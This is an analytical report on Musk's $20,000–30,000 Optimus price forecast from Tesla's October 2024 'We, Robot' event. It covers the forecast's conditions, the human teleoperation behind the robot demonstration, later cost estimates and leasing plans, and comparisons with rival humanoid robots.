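# Elon Musk's October 2024 forecast of a $20,000–30,000 Optimus robot

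## What Musk forecast, and on what conditions

Optimus is a humanoid robot, roughly the size of a person, meant to work in places and with tools made for people. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, has been developing it since 2021. On 10 October 2024, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told an audience in California that Optimus would sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in the long term and that everyone on Earth would want one.

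Tesla announced the project at an event called AI Day in August 2021. It had no robot to show, so a dancer in a unitard stood in for one, according to NBC Miami's *Elon Musk claims Optimus robots could make Tesla a $25 trillion company* (2024). A prototype walked on stage in September 2022, and a slimmer second generation followed in December 2023. The planned robot stands 173 cm tall and weighs 57 kg. Musk argues that it makes sense for a carmaker to build one because the batteries, motors, gearboxes, software and onboard computer from Tesla's cars all carry over to what he called "a robot with arms and legs instead of a robot with wheels".

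The October 2024 event, "We, Robot", took place at the Warner Bros. studio in Burbank and was mostly about vehicles. Musk presented the Cybercab, a two-door taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and the Robovan, a bus for up to 20 people. Optimus came last. A group of the robots walked out, danced, waved at guests and handed them things. People controlled some of the robots' actions remotely, which is called teleoperation. The blog post *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes teleoperation from pre-programmed motion, in which a robot follows fixed instructions, and from autonomous operation, in which the robot's own software decides what to do.

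### The words at the event

Musk gave the price twice. According to the transcript of an eight-minute cut of the event on Dailymotion, he first said that at scale the robot "would cost something like, I don't know, $20,000, $30,000", then added, "Probably less than a car, is my prediction, long term." He said it would take Tesla "a minute" to get to the long term. He then repeated the price more firmly, saying that at scale "you should be able to buy an Optimus robot" for probably $20,000 to $30,000 in the long term. Tsui (2024), in *Here's Everything Tesla Claimed It Will Make Last Night*, printed almost the same words the next day, and a shorter recap, also on Dailymotion, has the first version.

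The price came with two conditions, "at scale" and "long term", and Musk gave no figure for either that night. "Less than a car" adds little. A $30,000 robot would cost less than Tesla's own cars, which then started at around $40,000, but not less than the Cybercab, which Musk had just promised for under $30,000.

Musk said Optimus could teach, babysit, walk the dog, mow the lawn, fetch the groceries, serve drinks or "just be your friend", and that "whatever you can think of, it will do". He expected it to be the biggest product ever, of any kind. The Dallas Morning News' *A robot to babysit your kids?* (2024) reports that, with 8 billion people on the planet, Musk thought "everyone's going to want their Optimus buddy".

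Musk gave no date for the robot. Tsui noticed this because Musk had given a date for the Cybercab minutes earlier. In CNBC's clip *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on the Cybercab* (2024), Musk says that the car will cost less than $30,000 and that production will start in 2026, or at any rate "before 2027". Fortune (2024) also quoted his accompanying aside, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." VentureBeat collected complaints about the evening, including some about vague timelines.

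### The earlier prices

By then, Musk had been talking about the robot's price for two and a half years. At a TED talk in April 2022, he said only that it would cost less than a car. Later that year, before any prototype had appeared, he wrote that people might be able to buy a robot as a birthday present for their parents "perhaps in less than a decade", according to Not Tesla App's *Musk discusses details and cost of Optimus robot, working prototype this year*.

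Musk gave the first firm figure at Tesla's second AI Day, on 30 September 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can 'raise the roof.'* (2022) reported his forecast that Tesla would make the robot by the millions and that it would cost under $20,000, and noted his record of missed deadlines. O'Brien (2022), who covered the event for the Associated Press, reported that the robot would be on sale "within three to five years", a window that opened at the end of September 2025 and closes at the end of September 2027.

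The October 2024 range was higher than Musk's 2022 forecast. The earlier maximum of $20,000 became the minimum, and the new maximum of $30,000 was 50% higher. Musk did not mention the change. He also did not say which year's dollars he meant, which matters for a price that may be many years away.

The figures in between do not climb steadily towards $30,000. On 26 March 2024 Musk wrote on X that a humanoid robot is far more complex per unit of mass than a car but would still end up "costing less than half of a car". Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla Optimus robot should cost 'less than half of a car'* (2024) converted this to $20,000 to $25,000, based on the average selling prices of a Tesla (just over $45,000) and a new car in the United States (about $47,000). Half of those averages is about $23,000, and Musk had said *less* than half, so $25,000 is higher than his wording implies. The same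 day a Tesla owner asked him whether the robot would cost $25,000 to $30,000, and Musk answered, "Less over time" (Teslarati, 2024).

In June, Musk told shareholders that Tesla might sell Optimus for "$20,000 or something". In September, he again said about $20,000 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a business podcast, according to *All-In Summit 2024* on Musk Wiki, a site that collects his interviews. The site paraphrases the price because the transcript runs the speakers together. In October, in Burbank, he gave a range of $20,000 to $30,000. Quartz wrote that he had "reiterated" this range, but his June and September figures were both at the bottom of it.

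### Unit cost, price and the million-a-year condition

Musk tends to use "cost" for both what Tesla spends to make a robot (unit cost) and what a customer pays to buy one (price). A monthly lease rate is a separate figure. The first of his two sentences in Burbank used the phrase "would cost something like", which could mean either unit cost or price. The second was about being able to buy a robot, so the $20,000 to $30,000 figure is a price.

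In the transcript of Tesla's *2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2024), held in June, Musk puts the unit cost at about $10,000 "at really high scale", against the selling price of about $20,000. He then supposes that Tesla makes 100 million robots a year, a tenth of a world output of one billion, and concludes that the company would earn about a trillion dollars of profit annually. A difference of $10,000 on each of 100 million robots does come to a trillion dollars, but this is gross profit, and research, distribution, repairs and taxes still have to come out of it. With the same unit cost and a price of $30,000, Tesla's gross profit would be two thirds of the price.

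The distinction between price and unit cost matters because either can change without the other. Tesla could meet the price forecast by selling early robots for $25,000 at a loss, without reaching the production cost needed to make that price profitable. It could also cut the unit cost to $10,000 and still charge $60,000 while demand exceeded supply, as one would expect if everybody wanted a robot.

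Musk's price forecast depends on high-volume production. His general rule, which he gave at the All-In Summit, is that the more of a product a factory makes, the closer its unit cost falls to the cost of its raw materials. The money spent on design, tooling and factory lines is spread over more units. A 57 kg robot contains far less material than a car, so Musk can expect it to be cheaper while granting that it is more intricate. He also gave shareholders a more specific reason. Tesla had found no supply chain for the motors, gearboxes and sensors that a humanoid robot needs, and had designed each of them from scratch. He suggested that without design for mass manufacture, such a robot would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Musk's general rule doesn't cover how quickly a manufacturer's costs would fall or whether buyers would get the saving.

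Musk first gave the public a checkable threshold for "at scale" six weeks after the event. On 21 November 2024, in an exchange on X about whether customers would get the Cybercab and Optimus for around $30,000 each, he wrote, "We need to reach >1M/year production volumes, but, long-term, yes". Benzinga (2024) presented this as Musk tempering expectations, and pointed out that he had not said whether he meant a million of each product or a million of the two together. The natural reading is a million of each, since a million Cybercabs would do little to make a robot's hand cheaper. It is more doubtful that he was tempering expectations, because "at scale" had been part of the forecast from the start, and Musk Wiki's account of the September interview already ties the $20,000 price to production by the million.

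A million robots a year is a high threshold. At the June meeting, Musk said Tesla had built six million vehicles in its entire history. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 he told investors Optimus should reach a million units a year by the end of the decade, potentially by 2029. Combined with the November post, this places the forecast price in about 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. If a price near $20,000 does require a million robots a year, Tesla would have to reach that output about two years ahead of Musk's target to keep the 2022 promise of a robot on sale at that price by September 2027.

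### Five parts that can be checked separately

The forecast is several claims in one, and they need not stand or fall together.

| Part | What Musk forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 to $30,000 | What Tesla charges to buy one robot outright |
| Volume | More than 1 million a year | Robots built in a year, whatever the line's designed capacity |
| Availability to buyers | People "able to buy" one | Robots handed to customers other than Tesla |
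| Wide ownership | A product "anyone could own" and everyone would want | The number of households that have one |
| Household ability | Childcare, errands, garden work, "anything you want" | Autonomous work in ordinary homes |

Tesla could reach the production volume without selling any robots to the public, by using them all in its own factories. It could also sell to the public at a price far above the forecast range. The other parts of the forecast depend most on household ability, since few families would spend $20,000 on a machine that only dances and hands out drinks. If a babysitting robot needs a remote operator, the family is in effect hiring a human babysitter, and somebody has to pay that person's wages on top of the robot's purchase price.

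Wide ownership is the loosest of the five. Musk forecast that everyone would want an Optimus, not that everyone would buy one. He made the same distinction in June 2024, when a shareholder asked about Tesla's referral programme. He replied that most people do want a Tesla but "simply do not have enough money to afford one". In the same answer, he guessed that the Model Y, Tesla's best-selling car, would sell about 5 million units if it cost less than $20,000. That is far fewer than 8 billion for a robot in the same price bracket. Supply would also limit ownership. Making one robot for each person alive would take 8,000 years at a million a year, or 80 years at the 100 million a year that Musk imagines for Tesla eventually, without replacing any that wear out.

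Musk's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it is conditional. He said, in effect, that if Tesla builds more than a million robots a year, the price will fall to $20,000 to $30,000. If output stays below a million, the forecast is compatible with any price, or with no robot being for sale. Even if Tesla made two million robots a year and charged $45,000, it could say that the forecast was for the long term, which had not arrived yet.

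Musk's forecast for the Cybercab, by contrast, is testable. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk reveals price of Tesla's fully autonomous Cybercab* reported that in 2026 an X user reminded Musk of a bet that Tesla would not sell a Cybercab to a customer for $30,000 or less before 2027, and asked whether he was saying that such a sale would happen. Musk replied, "Yes." Because the forecast specifies a product, a buyer, a price and a deadline, anyone will be able to tell on 1 January 2027 who won the bet.

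Musk argues that being late is not the same as being wrong. He told the June meeting that he had been "pathologically optimistic" from birth, "but I do deliver in the end". The Cybertruck gives him some support, since many had said the pickup would never come out and Tesla was shipping up to 1,300 a week by the time of the meeting. Optimus gives him less, since he said in 2022 that production could start in 2023, and it did not. But "in the end" does not help someone decide whether to believe a price today. Musk's dated statements are more useful for that, even though he made them on other occasions. He said that a robot would be on sale by the end of September 2027 and that Tesla would make a million a year by 2029 or 2030.

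## What the demonstration showed, and how far people controlled the robots

Household ability was the only one of the forecast's five parts that Tesla presented to the audience in Burbank. Musk told the guests, "The Optimus robots will walk among you. Please be nice," and about 20 robots then spent the evening dancing in a gazebo, pouring beer, handing out snacks, posing for selfies, playing charades and rock-paper-scissors, and chatting with the crowd. This was the first time people outside Tesla could interact directly with Optimus, according to *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, by Bloomberg's Ludlow and Welch in the Los Angeles Times. *Elon Musk’s Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla’s robo-taxi unveil* (Hetzner, 2024), in Fortune, quotes John Stringer, the founder of a Silicon Valley club for Tesla owners, as saying "Crazy, I'm talking to a robot," though he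 was very probably talking to a Tesla employee.

### Who controlled what

Unnamed sources inside Tesla told Bloomberg that employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, but that the robots walked without external control. Then, on 16 October, the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". In the long extract printed in Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted*, he does not specify which movements an operator controlled.

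Christian Hubicki, who runs a robotics laboratory and specialises in legged robots, gave the most detailed outside account. He studied videos of the event and discussed them on the science podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe (*SGU Episode 1006*, 2024). He thought he could see pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated control at different moments.

The robots' own software controlled their walking and balance. Kovac, Bloomberg's sources and Hubicki agree on this, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous* reported that a Tesla engineer told the technology blogger Robert Scoble the same thing. There is also a physical reason to believe it, since staying upright takes constant small corrections for tilt and shifting weight, which an operator in another room can't feel. Kovac counted one fall in about four hours, when a guest's handbag caught a robot's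 hand.

It is less clear who steered the robots. A robot can keep its own balance while a person tells it where to go. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* cited Electrek's observation that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stood near each robot. Nobody seems to have explained what the devices were for.

The Decoder counted five dancing robots. Hubicki thought the dance was a pre-recorded routine performed in unison, which robots have been doing for decades. Kovac's statement that the robots danced "on their own" is compatible with this, since nobody has to steer a robot while it plays back a recording. The German technology site heise was less sure, and in *We, Robots* called the extent of human help with the dance completely unclear.

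When the robots poured drinks or played games, people controlled their arms, heads and shoulders. Hubicki said the operator usually wears a suit with sensors that track the joints and a virtual-reality headset that tracks the head, and the robot copies the operator's movements. In the videos he saw, the robots stood in place while people controlled them, and only their legs moved autonomously, to keep the robots upright. He guessed that Tesla did not want arm movements to unbalance a walking robot near guests. The robots are heavy and made of metal, so a fall could hurt someone.

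The voices were almost certainly human too. They differed from robot to robot, and the answers came immediately, with matching gestures. One voice stumbled over the word "autonomous", a slip that The Verge's *The Optimus robots at Tesla’s Cybercab event were humans in disguise* (2024) also reported. The slip and the variety of voices are better evidence of human speakers than the speed of the answers, because some voice chatbots could already answer quickly by then.

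### Why Tesla needed operators

Tesla had not originally planned to show Optimus at the event. According to Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, Musk asked for the robots about three weeks beforehand, and a person familiar with the matter said this left too little time to get the software ready. The late request may explain why Tesla used so much teleoperation that night, but the robots may have needed more than a few extra weeks of work to operate without it.

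Hubicki's account of the field suggests a much longer wait. In the best recent papers, he said, a pair of robot arms might do about 12 household tasks with "up to 80%" reliability. Researchers would celebrate that result, but a robot bartender with 80% reliability would spoil one beer in five.

Software for walking was further ahead because engineers can train it in simulation. They can model a foot on a floor quite accurately, and what the software learns carries over to the real robot. Frying an egg or squirting ketchup is much harder to simulate, so for such tasks many laboratories have a person teleoperate the robot, record the movements and train a neural network to copy them. Teleoperation is a normal step in building an autonomous robot. A reporter had told Hubicki that Tesla was advertising for dozens of people to collect this kind of data around the clock. He thought the company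 could end up with the largest collection in the field, but he doubted that this would be enough to make the robots reliable.

### The dispute over disclosure

During the webcast, Musk did not mention the robots' human operators. Neither he nor Tesla replied when Fortune asked why. His list of uses that night, from babysitting to mowing the lawn, only makes sense for an autonomous machine, and many viewers assumed they were watching one.

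Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, thought the remote control was worth celebrating but called it "totally dishonest to demo these as autonomous robots". Jeremy Judkins, who makes videos about Tesla, wrote that the company had "misled millions of people" who watched the livestream. Among journalists, Hetzner called the robots in the crowd "metal marionettes", and Gizmodo accused Musk of having misled viewers before, with a video he posted in January 2024 of Optimus folding a shirt. The operator's hand kept straying into the picture. Gizmodo credited that video with prompting Tesla's competitors to add the words "no teleoperation" to their videos.

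The main point in Tesla's defence is that the operators did not lie about their role when guests asked directly, as the podcast host Steven Novella granted in *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot*. When one guest asked a bartending robot whether someone was controlling it remotely, it replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous." Scoble got a vaguer reply when he asked another robot how much of it was AI. The voice said it couldn't disclose that, then conceded that "it might be some".

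The Verge's reporter did not think Tesla had gone out of its way to fool anyone. The reporter found the human control obvious from the videos and saw no sign that the guests felt betrayed. Hubicki found it so obvious that he wondered whether he had missed an announcement. But Gene Munster, who assesses technology companies as managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, said he had been "fooled" at the event. People watching at home could not question the robots.

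Hubicki said that one could infer an intent to mislead because Tesla has investors to impress, but that outsiders could not know. His remedy was to put the operator beside the robot, in full view. Musk could also have made the human control clear with one sentence on stage.

### What investors made of the evening

Tesla's shares had their worst day in more than two months after the event, but the drop is weak evidence about Optimus. Bloomberg's reporters attributed the poor reception to the lack of technical detail and the vague plans for the robotaxi business, and many guests named the robots as the highlight.

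Nancy Tengler, chief executive of Laffer Tengler Investments, told clients that "Optimus stole the show" and that the robots looked remarkably human. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had believed before the event. Munster accepted that he had been fooled but still saw a "window into the potential around these products". Another analyst, whom Entrepreneur did not name, expected every household to have an Optimus within three years (by October 2027).

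The demonstration showed that the public would enjoy meeting a humanoid robot, but the guests were also enjoying the conversation and judgement of the people controlling it. An autonomous Optimus in October 2024 would have been much less enjoyable to meet, so Tengler's and Ives's impressions are weak evidence of demand for the robot Tesla could have built at the time.

The evidence on hardware is stronger. Omar Qazi, a prominent Tesla supporter, dared critics to build a robot and "make it walk through a crowded event without hurting anyone". Rev Lebaredian, a robotics executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought Optimus deserved more credit than scorn, according to Business Insider. Hubicki was impressed by the hands and by Tesla having some 20 working robots, since he would have expected many of them to fall over because of a loose wire. But he did not think Tesla was years ahead. Honda's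 Asimo, a humanoid robot released in 2000, had walked, run and picked up objects autonomously long before.

In a research note quoted in Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024), Adam Jonas of the bank Morgan Stanley called the event "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility" and saw nothing new that clearly showed significant progress. In the same article, Toni Sacconaghi of the research firm Bernstein, a long-standing sceptic about Tesla, took the work remaining on Optimus as a sign that "cost estimates may still be too low".

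Sacconaghi meant Tesla's costs in general. Guests could not have judged a robot's unit cost by watching it pour beer. The operators' wages are easier to estimate. At $15 an hour, one full-time operator costs about $30,000 a year, which is the top of Musk's price range for the robot.

The evening was also too short to test durability. Twenty robots worked for four hours, or about 80 robot-hours in total, and there was one fall. Hubicki considered that a success for research robots, but less so for a product. A family using its robot for four hours a day would reach 80 hours in 20 days, and would have no Tesla engineers nearby to help if it fell.

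### Later demonstrations

Tesla answered the criticism with a video on 17 October 2024. In the captions, it claimed that Optimus could now "explore unseen spaces autonomously", avoid people and obstacles, and pick up significant loads. Novella welcomed the labelling but pointed out that Tesla had filmed in a controlled setting, that nobody outside the company knew how many takes the video had needed, and that the robot did only some of what guests had seen in Burbank.

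In October 2025 Musk began denying teleoperation. He replied to a post on X about a video of Optimus practising martial arts that it was "AI, not tele-operated". That month a robot also squared up to the actor Jared Leto at the premiere of the film *Tron: Ares*, and Musk told investors, "Nobody was controlling it." *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported both statements. If both are true, no operator was moving the robot's limbs, but it could still have been following moves that engineers chose in advance, as Hubicki believed the dancers in Burbank had done. Preset moves would not be enough for a task such as folding a stranger's laundry, which requires the robot to work out what to do next.

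The doubts returned in early December 2025, at Tesla's "Autonomy Visualized" event in Miami. An Optimus that was handing out water knocked some bottles off a table, raised both hands to its head and fell over backwards. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* argued that the robot was copying an operator taking off a headset. The gesture does look like that, and it is hard to think of another reason for a robot with nothing on its head to make it, but this is an inference from one video. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that nobody knew what had happened, and Tesla did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

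Even if Electrek is right about Miami, Musk may have been telling the truth about the kung fu, because Tesla could have used an operator for the bottles and software for the fight. The bottles matter more for the household forecast, though, because handing someone a drink is close to what Musk said Optimus would do at home. Fourteen months after Burbank, Tesla apparently still did not trust the robot to do it alone.

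Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund, challenged Tesla to offer better proof by showing Optimus doing real, economically useful tasks at scale. Days later, according to Asianet Newsable, Musk reshared an AI-generated video of Optimus as a construction worker and a karate fighter.

Genuine footage can also mislead. In New York University's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, NYU roboticist Ludovic Righetti noted that every shot in one of Tesla's promotional videos lasted only two or three seconds, except one of a slow walk on flat ground. He said that when he doesn't see a whole task in a single shot, it usually suggests the robot doesn't perform the task well.

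Musk has promised something closer to what Righetti asks for. In a November 2026 interview, he said Tesla would release a real demonstration of Optimus in everyday interaction within two months (宋, 2026, *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频*). The deadline is therefore about mid-January 2027.

Tesla's demonstrations in early December showed less. Musk presented "Groktimus", software that combines Tesla's vision technology with the AI model Grok to control a computer in real time, and had it play games live. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, described this as a way to show technology meant for Optimus, but playing computer games doesn't test whether a robot can handle slippery glasses or loose wires. On 5 December an Optimus appeared in London and waved to visitors, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026).

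To advertise the London visit, Tesla's British branch posted a clip of a robotic hand fitting parts into a watch, adding a card to a house of cards and picking up a raspberry without crushing it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that in October Musk had still listed hands among the robot's unsolved problems. The clip had 3.87 million views within two days. 박 (2026) presumed in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* that it was concept footage.

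## What Optimus may cost, and what other humanoid robots sell for

In Burbank, Musk said a customer would pay $20,000 to $30,000 for an Optimus. Thirteen months later he gave the same range for what the labour and materials to make one would cost Tesla. In his latest estimate, each robot would cost about $30,000 to make at first and about $20,000 later. If he is right, Tesla would make no gross profit selling early robots for $30,000 or later ones for $20,000.

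### Musk's estimates in order

| Date | Figure | What it measures | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | About $10,000 | Unit cost | "Really high scale" |
| October 2024 | $20,000 to $30,000 | Price | "At scale", later put at more than 1 million a year |
| January 2025 | Under $20,000 | Unit cost | Steady output above 1 million a year |
| 6 November 2025 | $20,000 | Unit cost (Tesla's goal) | "At scale" |
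| 14 November 2025 | $20,000 to $30,000 | Labour and materials | About a year after reaching 1 million a year |
| 6 November 2026 | About $30,000, later about $20,000 | Unit cost | None reported |
| 3 December 2026 | Near the Cybercab's expected cost | Unit cost | None reported |

Musk gave the January 2025 figure on an earnings call, in reply to a shareholder's question about the price. *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025) includes the transcript. Musk said he was confident that the unit cost would be under $20,000 at a production rate of a million robots a year. He compared Optimus with the Model Y, which Tesla makes in similar numbers. Optimus has much less mass and complexity than a car, so he expected it to be "half the cost or something like that".

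The arithmetic works, since Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, had said earlier in the call that the company's average cost per car was now below $35,000, and half of that is $17,500. The comparison is also more reasonable than it sounds, because it allows for a robot some 20 times as expensive as a car for its weight. A Model Y weighs about two tonnes, so it costs Tesla something like $17 a kilogram, while a 57 kg robot at $20,000 would cost about $350 a kilogram.

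Twenty times may not be enough. Carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers that have made similar ones for decades, whereas Musk said on the same call that Optimus had "an entirely new supply chain". Its design was also not final. He said making a prototype manufacturable, reliable and cheap is at least 100 times harder than building the prototype, which is a reason to be careful with any cost estimate he makes before mass production.

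Musk then separated the price from the cost. "The price of Optimus will be set by the market demand," he said, and demand would not be a problem "even at a high price". He expected Tesla would never be able to build enough robots. These statements undercut the Burbank forecast more than any of his cost figures do, because they leave Tesla with no commercial reason to charge as little as $30,000.

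His revenue forecast on that call also fits poorly with a low price, though it doesn't rule one out. Musk thought Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion, presumably per year, and spoke of Tesla making 100 million robots annually. That works out to more than $100,000 of revenue for each new robot. Tesla could also reach $10 trillion by selling 400 million robots a year at $25,000, or by charging existing owners for software and services.

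At the shareholder meeting on 6 November 2025, Tesla said it aimed to produce each robot for $20,000 at scale, measured as cost of goods sold. Juurikas (2025) reported this goal in *Roundup* and predicted that Tesla would "certainly command a higher price" at launch, but Tesla did not announce a price.

Eight days later, at an investment conference run by the fund manager Ron Baron, Musk was more cautious. Baron said a Japanese company's factory robots cost $50,000 to $100,000 and asked about the $20,000 Musk was describing for Optimus. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Musk's "rough guess" was $20,000 to $30,000 for labour and materials, which he called "a pretty safe estimate". He expected Tesla to reach that cost about a year after production reached a million robots a year, because cutting costs takes a lot of effort. This time he specified current-year dollars.

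"Labour and materials" leaves out the costs of wear on factory equipment, warranty repairs and delivery, which Tesla also has to recover from customers.

In the same conversation Musk explained why the hands are a large part of the problem. Each hand and forearm contains 50 actuators, each made up of a motor, a gearbox and power electronics, so a robot has 100 before counting the legs, hips and shoulders. If each actuator cost $50, the hands and forearms would take up $5,000, a quarter of a $20,000 budget, and at $100 each they would take up half.

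Musk returned to Baron's conference on 6 November 2026. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉Optimus机器人考虑只租不卖，生产力是人类的5倍* (2026), relaying an English-language post by Not a Tesla App, reported that he put the unit cost at about $30,000 at first, roughly that of a car, and expected it to fall to about $20,000. He agreed that Optimus would eventually be much cheaper to make than a car.

Musk's "at first" could refer to the robots that Tesla began making in October 2026 or to the first period of full production. The second reading fits better with his forecast a year earlier of $20,000 to $30,000 only after a year at a million units. A unit cost of $30,000 would be remarkable for the first robots off a new line, with almost every part new, and Tesla has published no accounts for Optimus that would confirm it.

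The latest statement is vaguer. According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a report on the shareholder meeting of 3 December, the cost of making Optimus will approach the expected cost of the Cybercab as the design matures. Tesla has not said what a Cybercab costs to make, but it opened invitation-only orders in November at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If Tesla earned a 20% gross margin on that price, the car would cost about $24,000 to make. But Tesla may be selling the first Cybercabs at a loss, and the cost of Optimus could approach the Cybercab's and still be far from it.

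Musk's estimate of the eventual unit cost has risen from $10,000 in June 2024 to about $20,000. The rise is not surprising, since Optimus's designers have spent two more years learning how hard its hands are to engineer. But it removes most of the margin he had when he expected to sell a robot that cost $10,000 to make for about $20,000.

### Turning a unit cost into a price or a lease

Gross margin is the share of the price left after subtracting the unit cost. To find the price, one divides the unit cost by one minus the margin. As an illustration, suppose that Tesla wants a gross margin of 20%:

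- A unit cost of $30,000 means a price of $30,000 ÷ 0.8 = $37,500.
- A unit cost of $20,000 means a price of $20,000 ÷ 0.8 = $25,000.

By Musk's own figures, an early Optimus would sell for more than he forecast, and a later one would sell for a price in the middle of his range. With the same margin, Tesla would have to get the unit cost down to $24,000 to sell the robot at $30,000, and to $16,000 to sell it at $20,000. Musk has not suggested a figure as low as $16,000 since January 2025.

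Tesla may never set a purchase price to compare with the forecast, however. Asked at the November 2026 conference how Tesla would sell the robot, Musk said he thought the company would probably lease it. 东方财富网's *马斯克最新透露：特斯拉可能将出租而非出售Optimus机器人* (2026) linked this to Tesla's wider move from one-off hardware sales to recurring income, such as subscriptions to its driver-assistance software, which bring in nearly $1 billion a year. It said the lease rate and terms were still unknown.

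Leasing would make sense for an unproven robot. Lambert reported that in October Musk named durability as one of the problems holding back customer deliveries, which Musk now expects in late 2027. A factory that leases a robot can return it when its fingers wear out, instead of being left owning a broken machine.

A monthly lease rate can look cheap or expensive depending on the length of the lease. Before interest and repairs, recovering $37,500 takes $625 a month over five years or about $1,040 a month over three. Anyone comparing a future Tesla lease with the forecast will therefore need to know how long it runs, who pays for repairs and whether the customer can keep the robot at the end.

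Tesla might also charge for the robot's work rather than for the machine. Musk said in November that Optimus would be five times as productive as a person. Five full-time workers at $15 an hour cost about $150,000 a year, so a factory owner who believed him would pay far more than $625 a month. A household would not, because few families spend $150,000 a year on housework. If Tesla is short of robots, it has a strong reason to lease them to factories first, at the highest rate factories will pay.

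By 4 December 2026 Tesla had not opened orders for Optimus or announced a price, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A month earlier, 东方财富网 had cited unnamed industry insiders who thought reservations might open in early December at an official price above $20,000, but Tesla did not open them at its shareholder meeting.

### How much output a lower cost would take

A fall from $30,000 to $20,000, the range Musk forecast, would cut the price by one third. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Engineers call this Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936.

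As a second illustration, suppose that the cost of Optimus falls 15% with each doubling. After *n* doublings the unit cost is $30,000 × 0.85ⁿ. Setting this equal to $20,000 gives

*n* = ln(2/3) ÷ ln(0.85) ≈ 2.5,

and 2 to the power 2.5 is about 5.6. Tesla would need to have built 5.6 times as many robots as it had when the unit cost was $30,000.

The 15% is an assumption. Tesla would need 3.5 times the output if costs fell 20% with each doubling, but about 14 times if they fell 10%. Nobody outside Tesla can measure the true rate yet, because that requires actual unit costs at different production volumes.

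The starting point matters even more. If the robot costs $30,000 when Tesla has built 10,000, it will cost $20,000 after about 56,000. In January 2025 Musk hoped to increase output tenfold each year and thought he might manage about half that. At fivefold annual growth, Tesla would go from 10,000 robots to 56,000 in a little over a year.

But if the cost is still $30,000 when Tesla has built its first million, it will have to build another 4.6 million. A factory making a million a year would take 4.6 years to build them. The second factory, which Tesla has begun building in Austin with a much larger planned capacity, could shorten that time if there are enough customers for the robots at the higher cost.

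### Outside estimates of the parts

Several banks have estimated a humanoid robot's bill of materials, which is the total cost of its parts. Analysts find out what suppliers charge for the motors, gears, screws, sensors, battery and computer, then add up the prices. The total excludes the cost of assembly, development and the factory.

Goldman Sachs wrote in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid robot had fallen in a year from $50,000–250,000 to $30,000–150,000, depending on the model. The range is wide, which limits its use for judging Optimus. In 2025, Bank of America estimated that the parts for a robot built mostly from Chinese components cost about $35,000, and expected that to fall to $13,000–17,000 some time between 2030 and 2035.

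In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a second-generation Optimus would cost about $46,000 using Chinese suppliers and about $131,000, nearly three times as much, without them.

These figures predate the version that Tesla started making in October 2026, and they could be too high for it. Tesla designs its own actuators and can make them in-house without paying a supplier's margin. But Musk's $30,000 is supposed to cover the whole cost of making a robot, and Morgan Stanley's lower figure is about 50% higher for the parts alone. To reach $30,000, Tesla would have had to cut costs substantially between the two generations.

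Depending on China saves Tesla money but also carries risk. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for certain rare-earth magnets used in compact electric motors, and Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus. At the December 2026 meeting a questioner pointed out that a million humanoid robots would need many millions of precision gears. Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reported, but he named no suppliers. Adding up supplier prices, as the banks do, will be a poor guide to Tesla's costs if it succeeds. If it fails, a shortage of gears alone could keep output far below a million robots.

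### What rival robots sell for

Some humanoid robots already cost less than Musk forecast for Optimus. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 in 2024 at $16,000 and its smaller R1 in 2025 at $5,900. It has sold thousands of humanoid robots, many of them to universities and developers.

These robots are much smaller than Optimus, though. The G1 is about 130 cm tall and weighs 35 kg, and the R1 is shorter and lighter. They can walk, dance and do acrobatics, often with a person operating them by remote control, but the basic versions have no working fingers. Buyers who want dexterous hands or want to program the robot pay more. Unitree's taller H1, which is about 180 cm, went on sale at around $90,000. The low prices of the G1 and R1 are good evidence that a company can make motors, joints and a balancing body cheaply, but poor evidence of what a robot that needs 100 actuators for its hands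 and forearms would cost.

NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, is closer to what Musk described in Burbank. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and is meant for housework. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and promised the first American deliveries for 2026. Renting for 40 months costs about as much as buying.

For chores that NEO can't yet do by itself, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely and sees the home through its cameras. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, an operator controlled it for every task. Putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes.

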